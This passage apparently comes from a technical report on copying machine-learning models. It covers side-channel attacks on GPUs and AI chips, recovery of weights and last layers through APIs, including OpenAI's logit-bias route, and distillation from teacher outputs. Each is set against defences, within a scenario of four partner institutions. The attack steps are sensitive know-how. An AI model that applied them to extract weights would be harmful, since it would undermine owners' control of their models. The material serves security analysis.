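In *Cache Telepathy* (2018), Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas used a program that ran on the same processor as the victim's and shared its cache, a small, fast memory. By timing its own memory accesses, their program could count how many of these blocks the victim's program processed. For VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers, this reduced the possible architectures from more than 4 × 10³⁵ to 16 with one mathematical library and 64 with another. The starting figure assumes that the attacker already knows the number and types of layers. For ResNet-50, the attack left 512 or 6,144 candidates. To find the right architecture, the attacker would still have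 to train and compare those that remain.

Later attacks targeted other hardware, mostly through physical access. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) describes tapping the connections between a processor, a graphics chip and its memory to learn when each operation starts and how much data it reads and writes. *TPUXtract* (2024) reports 99.91 per cent accuracy in recovering layer settings from the electromagnetic emissions of Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip. The models tested included ResNet-50.

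An attacker may not have to touch the machine. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, recovered architectures from a GPU's emissions several metres away, even through walls. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports that they identified the layer structure with up to 97.6 per cent accuracy. *Energon* (2025) identified a transformer's family from a GPU's power use and temperature, with 95 per cent accuracy for language models and 91 per cent for vision models. Identifying a family is easier than reconstructing an unfamiliar design, because a classifier chooses only among the families it was trained on.

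Institutions A to D already know their joint model's architecture, so they would learn nothing new from these attacks. The attacks are more useful to customers and outsiders, because testing one candidate architecture can take days of training and the attacks on weights described below all assume a known architecture. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, recognising the public model also gives the copier most of the weights, or close approximations of them. Keeping the architecture secret does little to prevent distillation, though, because the student model can have a different one.

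### Response times through an API

A customer with no access to the machine can still measure how quickly an API responds. Many providers use prompt caching, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. If a new prompt starts with the same text, the model skips that part and responds sooner.

This kind of caching works only in a decoder-only transformer, where a word's activations don't depend on the words after it. In an encoder, they depend on the whole text, so changing the ending makes the stored results useless. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this difference to investigate the undisclosed architecture of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search.

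The researchers sent 5,000-token prompts whose first 95 per cent matched an earlier prompt, and compared 250 of the response times with 250 for unrelated prompts. The matching prompts got faster responses, so the model is decoder-only, assuming it is a transformer. A test of this size used about 34 million tokens, which cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat services in the study.

The test revealed one fact about the model's design but nothing about its weights. It would reveal even less about a chat model, since practically all chat models are decoder-only. Gu and colleagues also found seven providers that shared stored results between customers. This sharing could let one customer detect another's prompts, but it doesn't leak the model. OpenAI has stopped the sharing for the tested model, but that doesn't prevent the architecture test, because a customer can run the test using only its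 own prompts.

### Recovering individual weights

To calculate a layer's output, a chip multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the products a few at a time, keeping the running sum in a small store called a register. When a new sum replaces the old one, some bits flip, and the number of flips affects the power use. Suppose the register holds 5 and the attacker knows the next input but not the weight:

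| Possible weight | New sum if the input is 2 | Bits that flip | New sum if the input is 3 | Bits that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| 4 | 13 | 1 | 17 | 2 |

If the measurements suggest one flip for the first input and two for the second, the weight is 4. On a real chip, many other operations run at the same time and obscure this signal. Attackers therefore measure the chip over a huge number of known inputs and look for the weight whose predicted flips best match the measurements.

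Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) did this in *BarraCUDA* on the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for devices such as cameras and drones. They removed its heatsink and placed a probe near the chip. They report recovering 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image classifier with millions of weights. This took up to 20 million measurements, recorded over ten days, and then about six minutes of calculation per weight. At that rate, calculating a million weights would take one computer more than 11 years, although many computers could share the work.

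The model in that experiment had random weights, which are easier to recover than trained ones. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* simulated the attack with enough noise to match the original results. With random weights, and with the correct earlier values supplied at each step, the simulated attack recovered 86 per cent of the weights it targeted in the first layer and 76 per cent in the second. With trained weights, realistic images and no correct values supplied, it recovered 34 per cent in the first layer and under 2 per cent in the second.

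Language models do most of their computation on a GPU's tensor cores, circuits built for matrix multiplication. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 first-layer weights of a two-layer image network from the tensor cores of a small NVIDIA device, using an average of 100,000 to 300,000 measurements per weight. They also recorded a gaming GPU running Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, with an antenna one metre away behind glass. After two million recordings, the correct values of the weights they targeted ranked near the top of 5,106 candidates.

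However, this second test assumed that the attacker already knew the other seven weights in each group of eight. Without knowing them, the attacker might have to consider around 20 trillion combinations for a single weight. Horvath and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept that is not yet practical to exploit.

### Recovering a working model

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* also reports a simulation of how many noise-free measurements it would take to recover a whole network. An image classifier with eight layers took 5,000 measurements, and VGG-11, with 11 layers, took 20,000. The attack failed on ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to recover, even with 200,000 measurements, by which point the computation cost more than $5,000.

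Deep layers are hard to recover because their inputs vary less, so the attacker has fewer ways to tell possible weights apart. Rounding also hides some weights. Between 8 and 16, for example, the 16-bit format in the simulation can only store multiples of 1/128, so adding 0.003 to a running sum of 8 leaves it at 8 and no bits flip. But a weight that doesn't change the sum also hardly affects the model's answers, which is why a copy as accurate as the original took only thousands of measurements, while exact recovery of even a simple network could take more than 150,000.

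Going from eight layers to 11 quadrupled the number of measurements. If the number kept quadrupling with every three further layers, A to D's 32-layer model would need about 330 million noise-free measurements. Two image classifiers are a weak basis for this estimate, and the real number could be far higher because a transformer layer contains several matrices in sequence. With realistic noise, the simulated attack failed at the first layer. The researchers doubt that their techniques would scale to large language models.

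A copier may not need to recover every layer, though. In these researchers' retraining experiment, described earlier, copies with more recovered layers needed fewer labelled images. Partial recovery could help in copying a language model, because the early layers are the easiest to recover by measurement and were the hardest to replace in Huang and colleagues' tests. Nobody seems to have tried recovering the early layers of a transformer this way and retraining the rest.

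For now, the key to the encrypted model file is an easier target for D than the weights. An attack on AES, a standard encryption method, needs fewer than ten noise-free measurements.

### From a small chip to a data centre

The Jetson Nano has one multiprocessor, the unit that contains a GPU's processing cores. Data-centre GPUs have many more, and Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues expect that an attacker might need several probes to cover them. A large model is spread over many GPUs, each with only some of the weights, so the attacker would have to measure every GPU. Removing a powerful GPU's heatsink to place a probe could make the GPU overheat and shut down.

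Busy services also process requests in batches. If an attacker sends one of the 64 texts in a batch, it doesn't know the other 63, which add noise to its measurements. In the 2023 experiments, which used a small GPU, increasing the batch size from 1 to 16 raised the number of measurements needed per weight only from about 300,000 to 500,000. The antenna test on Llama avoided the problem by filling each batch with copies of the same text.

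D could do the same, because it runs the data centre and may also query the model. Batching therefore protects better against an outsider with an antenna than against D. Forcing the program to shut down after a set amount of output would slow D's measurements, but the limit would have to count tokens rather than answers, because each new token requires another pass through the model.

### Defences and their costs

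The most direct defence against another customer's program is to give the model its own server, which leaves some capacity idle. Yan and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, dividing the cache between programs, which slows each program somewhat because it has less cache. Operators can also restrict access to performance counters, which record events such as memory reads, but developers then lose a tool for finding slow code. None of these defences stops D, because D controls the machine and can attach its own instruments.

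Fixed-time execution makes fast and slow cases take the same amount of time. For prompt caching, Gu and colleagues propose delaying the response when the model reuses stored results. Customers lose the speed advantage, but the provider still saves computation. Turning caching off is safer but loses both benefits.

Padding hides a layer's size by adding numbers that don't affect the result. If the operator padded the square matrix in the earlier example from 4,096 to 5,120 in both directions, a copier could no longer infer the true width from the running time, but the multiplication would take 56 per cent more work. Padding does little to protect the weights, because the chip still has to process the real ones.

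With added noise, an attacker needs more measurements. In the simulations with the eight-layer network, doubling a low level of noise raised the number of measurements needed for a working copy from about 200,000 to 400,000. After a second doubling, 800,000 were not enough. The chip can also shuffle the order of its multiplications, so that the attacker doesn't know which weight a measurement belongs to. Masking splits each number into random parts, much like secret sharing inside a single chip. Splitting every weight into two parts at least doubles the number of multiplications.

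Metal shielding would block an antenna at a distance without slowing the model, but D could open the shield. When Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues reported their attack, NVIDIA acknowledged it and recommended that users prevent physical access. A, B and C cannot follow that advice while D hosts the machine.

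## How much of the weights can be calculated from API answers?

An API customer who can't measure the hardware can still learn about the weights from the model's answers. The model calculates each answer from its weights, so each answer gives the customer an equation with the weights as unknowns. With enough of these equations, the customer can calculate every weight of a small model. Researchers have so far recovered only the last layer of commercial language models.

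### Solving for the weights of a linear model

Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by secret weights and adds the results, so y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A customer sends it (1, 1) and gets 5, then sends (1, 2) and gets 7. The second sum has one more w₂ than the first, so w₂ is 2 and w₁ is 3. The customer now has the whole model and can calculate any other answer without paying for it.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) calculated the weights of models they had trained in their own accounts on commercial services. Many were logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The services returned the probability to many decimal places, so the researchers could convert it back into the weighted sum. They needed d + 1 answers for a two-class model with d inputs and a constant term. On Amazon's service, copying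 a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

A small neural network with 2,225 unknowns was harder to copy because its equations aren't linear, but a copy fitted to 11,125 answers agreed with the original on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. When the API returned only the most likely class, the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

The number of queries needed to copy a model depended on the model's size, not on the amount of training data. At Google's prices at the time, copying one of the two-class models would have cost less than ten cents, however much its owner had spent on data. The excludability ratio of such a model could be practically zero.

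### Finding the bends in a ReLU network

In many neural networks, each neuron calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As an input to the network changes, the output follows a straight line until some neuron's sum crosses zero, where the line bends.

Suppose a neuron calculates x₁ + 2x₂ − 4 and the network multiplies its result by 3. With x₂ at 0, the output stays at zero until x₁ reaches 4, then rises by 3 per unit. With x₁ at 0, it stays at zero until x₂ reaches 2, then rises by 6 per unit. The slopes show that the second weight is twice the first, and the positions of the bends give the constant. The copier can't tell whether the weights are 1 and 2 with a later multiplication by 3, or 3 and 6 with none, but both versions give the same answers.

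In a larger network, the copier also has to work out which side of the bend the neuron is active on, because the change in slope is the same either way. It then recovers the network layer by layer, using the recovered layers to calculate the next layer's inputs. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains that a bend from a deeper neuron may reveal only some of that neuron's weights, because some earlier neurons are switched off at that point. The copier therefore has to find several bends that belong to the same neuron and combine the weights they reveal. A defence called TraintoDefend is meant to make this matching harder by giving neurons similar weights, and the paper presents a way round it.

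### From full scores to labels alone

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov copied a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ on any input. For a network with 4,000 parameters, about 370,000 queries brought the error below 10⁻¹². Both attacks used the networks' numerical outputs. The number of queries stayed manageable as networks grew, but the computing time could grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

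*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced extraction techniques whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. It tested them on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extended extraction to networks whose neurons multiply negative numbers by a learned factor instead of replacing them with zero. It recovered a network with 31,481 parameters from about 2.9 million queries, with no parameter off by more than 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

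If an API returns only a label such as "cat" or "dog", the copier can't measure slopes directly and has to search for inputs on the border between two classes. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that this search can become impractical as networks get deeper. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) nevertheless used labels alone to copy networks with four and six hidden layers, each with only 16 neurons. Each copy gave the same label as the original on more than 98 per cent of 100,000 test inputs, though these were random noise rather than images.

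Other recent work relaxes further limits. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) includes tests on LeNet-5, a small image network with a more varied structure. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) covers the case where the copier doesn't know the architecture.

Deep layers are still hard to copy, even with access to the network's internals. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack the original network's gradients, hidden activations and parameters. In their largest ReLU test network, the attack recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer. It recovered 51 to 57 when the network used Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. This is probably because a ReLU neuron passes nothing on when it is switched off.

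Some networks are also impossible to copy efficiently. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) proves this with networks whose output is zero except inside a small box of inputs. If ten inputs can each take 100 values and only one combination gives a non-zero answer, the copier has 10²⁰ combinations to search. This is a worst case, and a useful trained model is unlikely to behave that way.

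### The last layer of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* lists several reasons why these attacks don't carry over to transformers. A copier can't change a word by a tiny amount to measure a slope. Transformers also contain operations that the attacks can't handle and are far larger than any network copied this way, and APIs round their answers. The paper therefore starts from the output end of the model.

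In its final step, a language model multiplies its last activations, the hidden vector h, by a matrix W. This gives z = Wh, a list of scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. W has many more rows than columns. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, it has 32,000 rows, one for each token, and 4,096 columns, one for each number in h. The 32,000 scores can therefore vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

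The same thing happens in a toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of two. Its hidden vectors for three prompts are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (4, −3), and the customer sees only the scores:

| Token | Secret row of W | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| bird | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 7 |

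Every score for prompt 3 is three times the score for prompt 1 minus twice the score for prompt 2. The column for any other prompt the customer tries will also be a combination of the first two, so the hidden width must be two.

The first two columns of scores also contain a transformed version of the last layer, W. Together they equal WG, where G is the matrix [2 1; 1 3] made from the two hidden vectors. The customer doesn't know G, but WG works just as well as W in a model whose earlier layers supply G⁻¹h instead of h. Long and colleagues' transforms rely on the same fact.

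Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in a table of numbers and measures how much the data vary along each. These measurements, called singular values, drop sharply after the last real direction. The position of the drop gives the hidden width, and the directions before it give the last layer, up to an unknown invertible matrix. On five of six public models, this method found the hidden width to within one dimension. The exception was the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

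### What OpenAI's API revealed

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned the complete list of scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias setting also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model from using a word. The researchers could use this setting to raise unlikely tokens into the top five, compare each token's score with that of a reference token, and build up the full list over many queries.

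With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models in early 2024:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Confirmed but unpublished | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Confirmed but unpublished | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

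OpenAI confirmed all five widths. The researchers recovered the last layers of ada and babbage almost exactly, apart from the unknown matrix, and later deleted the data. They did not run the full attack on the gpt-3.5 models. The paper's headline estimate of under $2,000 is for the instruct version, and the chat version, 1106, would have cost about four times as much.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They used nearly 6,000 sets of scores to estimate that gpt-3.5-turbo's width was at most 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two, and that faulty outputs had inflated the estimate. They inferred from the width that about seven billion parameters were active for each token, but this result is much weaker than the width estimate because models of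 many different sizes could share that width.

Narrowing down the unknown matrix G would take far more answers, though a copier who only wants a working model doesn't need to find it. Most language models rescale their hidden vectors to a fixed length before the last layer, so the vectors lie on a sphere and the scores lie on an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). Fitting that ellipsoid would determine the last layer up to a rotation. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. They extrapolated that the calculation would take thousands of years for a model with 70 billion parameters.

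### Limiting probabilities and score controls

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. An API that hides probabilities but keeps logit bias still leaks the scores, because a customer can measure how much bias makes a token the most likely one. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* estimates that the attack is roughly ten times cheaper when the API offers both probabilities and logit bias. Expense also protects the model less than it seems to, because customers can share results. Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that once somebody had collected enough complete sets of scores from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, each further set would take about 800 calls instead of 25,000.

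*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reported no known way to recover complete scores from an API without logit bias, but removing logit bias takes a useful control away from customers. The paper suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens. However, such a list reveals the order of the tokens, as Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*. A customer can ban the top token, see which one replaces it, ban that one too, and continue through the vocabulary.

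Their experiments on Pythia 70M, a small public model with 50,304 tokens, show that complete rankings are enough to approximate the last layer. The approximation is much coarser than one made from probabilities, and the largest test used 65,536 rankings. Collecting that many with a ban list, at one query per token, would take about 3.3 billion queries. Allowing only a short ban list would prevent this. For APIs that deliberately publish rankings, the paper recommends showing no more tokens than the model's hidden width, which hides the weights but reveals the width.

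Providers can also add random noise to the scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) tested this on a toy model with a width of 64. Even when the noise was as large as the typical score, the attack found the correct width. The error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise, so noise protects the weights better than the width. But it makes the probabilities less accurate for honest customers.

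Many providers have stopped offering the probabilities, which blocks the cheapest way to calculate the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in their 2025 paper that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering them, and only for a few models.

### Why the attack stops at one layer

LLaMA 7B's last matrix has about 131 million weights, roughly 2 per cent of the model. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is 0.4 per cent. The last matrix turns the final hidden vectors into scores, but the earlier layers do nearly all the computation that produces those vectors, so someone who copied only the last matrix would have no useful input for it.

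The linear algebra doesn't extend to those layers because they contain non-linear operations. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports no obvious way to recover a second layer. Khilar argues that much of the missing information isn't in the answers. In one toy model, the inputs to a layer used only 8 of 64 dimensions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output.

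This argument rules out recovering the exact weights, but not building a working copy. Khilar's examples are also far simpler than a transformer, and the note leaves a proof for realistic models to future work.

### What the last layer adds for a partner

A partner that already holds other layers can learn more from the scores than an outsider can. Suppose A, B and C held all 32 layers of the joint model, and D kept only the final matrix secret. The three could run any prompt through their layers and calculate the hidden vector themselves. In the toy model, they would know that the hidden vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3) gave "fish" scores of 3 and 4. The equations 2a + b = 3 and a + 3b = 4 have one solution, so the secret row is (1, 1). With enough prompts, they could calculate all of W in the same way, with no unknown matrix left over. So if the API reveals scores, withholding only the final matrix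 gives D almost no protection.

In the arrangement described at the start, D also holds layers 25 to 32, which the three would have to replace by retraining. The scores could help with that retraining too. C already sees the activations that enter D's block. If C queries the model and receives complete scores, it can recover the last layer up to G and convert each set of scores into the hidden vector that D's layers produced, in the form G⁻¹h. C would then have both the inputs and the outputs of D's block, even though no partner holds layers after it. C doesn't need to know G, because a replacement block can learn to produce G⁻¹h directly.

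With A and B's help, C would have the first 24 layers, the recovered last matrix and thousands of target numbers per token for training the eight missing layers. This may not save much training, since similar data brought no visible advantage in Huang and colleagues' small experiment. D can remove any advantage by releasing only text, and then its partners would have to train their replacement on the same words any customer sees.

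## How much of a model's ability can be learned from its answers?

If the partners release only text, nobody has the scores needed to calculate the last layer. But text is enough for distillation, which means training a student model on the teacher's answers. How good the student becomes depends heavily on what it could already do and on how well the copier's questions cover the tasks the copier wants it to perform.

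### How a student learns from a teacher

The copier chooses prompts, for example 10,000 mathematics problems, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. The student usually starts as a public model that can already write fluently and answer many factual questions. The copier trains it to predict each answer one token at a time from the prompt and the tokens before it. The copier then tests the student on problems that weren't in the training set, because a student can score well on familiar problems by memorising them.

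At each position, the student gives every possible token a probability q. If the copier has only the teacher's text, the loss is −ln q_s, where s is the token the teacher wrote. If the copier has the teacher's probabilities p, the loss is −Σ p_a ln q_a, summed over every token a. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version that first divides both models' scores by a number called the temperature. The students in that study did best at a temperature of 1, which leaves the scores unchanged.

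Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. With either loss, a training step moves each token's score in proportion to its target probability minus the student's current one:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Student's probabilities | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Adjustment from the full distribution | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
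| Adjustment if the teacher wrote "Canberra" | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Adjustment if the teacher wrote "Sydney" | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Adjustment if the teacher wrote "Melbourne" | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

When the student trains on the full distribution, its loss starts at 0.99 and reaches its minimum of 0.80 when the two sets of probabilities match. Training on a sampled word raises only that word's score, and the word is "Melbourne" one time in ten. Averaged over many samples, the adjustments equal those from the full distribution, so the student eventually learns the same thing from text. But estimating Melbourne's 10 per cent with a typical error of one percentage point takes about 900 samples, while the full distribution contains the exact figure. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them would never appear in the samples.

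A student trained on the teacher's text also gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation provides that practice by having the student write the text and learn from the probabilities the teacher gives at each position. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that one such run with Alibaba's public Qwen models took 197 hours on an H100 chip, compared with about 50 for generating the teacher's text in advance. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) argues that on-policy distillation is possible only for someone who has the teacher's weights. This limit applies to most API customers, but not to institution D, which calculates the joint model's probabilities itself. D could submit the student's text as a prompt and get the teacher's probabilities at every position without having A's, B's or C's layers.

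### What students learned from ChatGPT

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several groups fine-tuned public models on its answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70 per cent of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal or better.

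The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13 per cent of the time, and the student 81 per cent. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. But training on the conversations did not improve scores on tests of general knowledge, programming or factual questions. Using more conversations did not help, but starting from a larger LLaMA model did.

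Gudibande and colleagues also trained students on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated to resemble one of the tests, Natural Questions. The scores on that test are percentages:

| Student | Before training | After broad conversations | After 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the larger student closed nearly two-thirds of the gap with a small set of well-chosen examples. But because the test accepts only exact short answers, some of the gain may have come from learning to answer briefly, and some of the loss from learning to chat.

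Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to use what it knows. The conversations they used for fine-tuning contained about a thousandth as much text as the pre-training data. They thought a weak model would need a dataset closer in size to the pre-training data to match ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks. The student models they tested were far weaker than today's public models, so the result is better evidence about weak students than about the limits of distillation.

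### Copying embedding models

Embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search, are easier to copy than chatbots because each answer consists of hundreds or thousands of precise numbers. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied the leading embedding models of OpenAI and Cohere, which returned 3,072 and 1,024 numbers per text. To make the copies, they trained two sizes of BERT, a public model from 2018, with 110 million and 340 million parameters.

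Collecting answers for the full dataset cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and training the larger student cost about $198. Each copy therefore cost less than $300. The table shows how well the smaller student searched the collection of web passages that its training texts came from. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how high relevant passages rank.

| Training texts | Copy of Cohere's model | Copy of OpenAI's model |
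|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 67.5 | 59.4 |
| 400,000 | 69.8 | 64.9 |
| 8.7 million | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| Original model | 71.1 | 71.7 |

The Cohere copy did better with 100,000 texts than the OpenAI copy did with 400,000. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere built its model from BERT too, because the company had published a BERT tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). If they are right, a student with the same origin as its teacher needs far less data, which would make it easier for partners who hold pieces of the same model to copy the rest.

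The copies were weaker on unfamiliar material. On 17 other search tasks, the larger copies averaged 47.1 and 46.7, about 89 per cent of the originals' scores. The training texts may have covered too few subjects. The copies' small size was probably not the reason, because Tamber and colleagues cite a publicly trained model as small as BERT base that nearly matched both commercial models on a similar benchmark.

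A copy can also be useful alongside the original. When Cohere's model encoded the documents and the larger student encoded the search queries, the average score on the 17 tasks was 51.9, compared with 52.8 when Cohere's model encoded both. A customer could therefore pay once to encode its documents and then search them with the copy for free.

### Learning from reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives a student model much more to imitate than an answer alone. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, along with smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on about 800,000 of R1's outputs. In the s1 project, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was trained on only 1,000 selected reasoning traces and then solved 15 of 30 mathematics competition problems, up from 8.

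*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) measured what the reasoning adds. The student was Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, and the teachers included commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The training sets had 5,238 school word problems from GSM8K and 5,000 harder competition problems from MATH.

*DistillGuard* (2026) started from a stronger student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions and solved mathematics problems well. Its teacher was a newer Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The table gives percentages of problems solved in the two studies:

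| Study and teacher | Test | Before training | Questions and answers only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allouah and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini | GSM8K | 0.8 | 3.4 | 54.8 |
| Allouah and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MATH | 1.0 | 11.3 | 16.3 |
| *DistillGuard*, Qwen3-14B | MATH-500, a subset of MATH | 68.4 | 31.4 | 67.8 |

The jump on GSM8K overstates how much mathematics the small student learned. A student trained on bare answers learns to answer without working anything out, so the comparison partly measures whether the student writes down its steps. The untrained student's score of below 1 per cent also suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. The reasoning added much less on the harder problems.

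The teacher's strength mattered surprisingly little on GSM8K. Students trained on traces from the three commercial models scored 52 to 55 per cent. In another of the paper's experiments, a student of the same size learned from a distilled DeepSeek model with only 7 billion parameters and scored about 58 per cent, still far below its teacher's 87 per cent. However, the DeepSeek model's complete reasoning was visible, whereas the commercial companies hide at least part of their models' reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's strength.

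In *DistillGuard*, the student already had most of the skills the tests measured. After distillation, its conversation score rose from 8.04 to 8.20 out of 10, but its programming score fell from 94.5 to 91.5. Training on bare answers more than halved its mathematics score. These figures come from single runs, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the drop in mathematics is too large for that.

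Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, found a similar but smaller drop, from 71.2 to 61.0 per cent, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers alone. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on output from GPT-5.4 mini. It scored 16.4 per cent when trained on the answers and OpenAI's short summaries of the reasoning, and 52.4 per cent when trained on reasoning that another model had reconstructed from the same material. The difference probably overstates the benefit of reconstruction, because training on the summaries may have made the Llama model worse than it was before. Even so, a copier clearly still has useful material to train on when the traces are withheld.

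Cost is not much of an obstacle at this scale. R1's traces in Zhang and colleagues' sample averaged about 6,100 tokens, so 10,000 traces would total about 61 million tokens and cost about $600 at an assumed price of $10 per million.

### Does a better teacher make a better student?

Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found they could predict a student's loss from its size, the number of tokens it learns from, and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data mattered only through their effect on its loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time can be as useful as a larger one with the same loss.

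A better teacher usually produces a better student. But once the teacher is much better than the student can imitate, improving the teacher further can make the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared Qwen teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters and found signs of a capacity gap in only some tasks and settings. On some tasks, at least one student scored lower after distillation than before, and on those tasks the teacher's strength did not predict the result.

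*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested how often students of different sizes could finish a correct solution after seeing part of it. A student with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71 per cent of the time, one with 1.7 billion 85 per cent, and one with 4 billion 92 per cent. A small student may therefore be unable to finish a solution even when it is given correct reasoning to continue from. The larger students gained less from matching the teacher's probabilities, because they had less left to learn.

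Some of the value of a teacher's training data also passes to its students. In *Rec-Distill* (2026), a study of models that recommend content to users, training the teacher on more data raised the teacher's improvement over an older model from 0.42 to 0.69 per cent. The student's improvement rose from 0.28 to 0.44 per cent, although the student never used the extra data. If the same holds for language models, a student of the joint model could benefit from confidential records that only institution A had contributed.

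Busbridge and colleagues found that the student outperformed its teacher in some of their runs, which included students larger than their teachers. But they found that distillation can't produce a lower loss than ordinary training when both have enough data and computing power, so a teacher mainly helps the student learn faster.

A copier might also surpass a teacher model by combining several teachers. Tamber and colleagues trained one student on the outputs of both commercial embedding models. It averaged 57.7 over six tests, above their single-teacher copies (56.7 and 55.0) but below the originals (59.1 and 60.2), and it beat both originals on only one test. For reasoning models, a copier could also continue training with reinforcement learning, which doesn't depend on the teacher's answers.

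### Starting from part of the original

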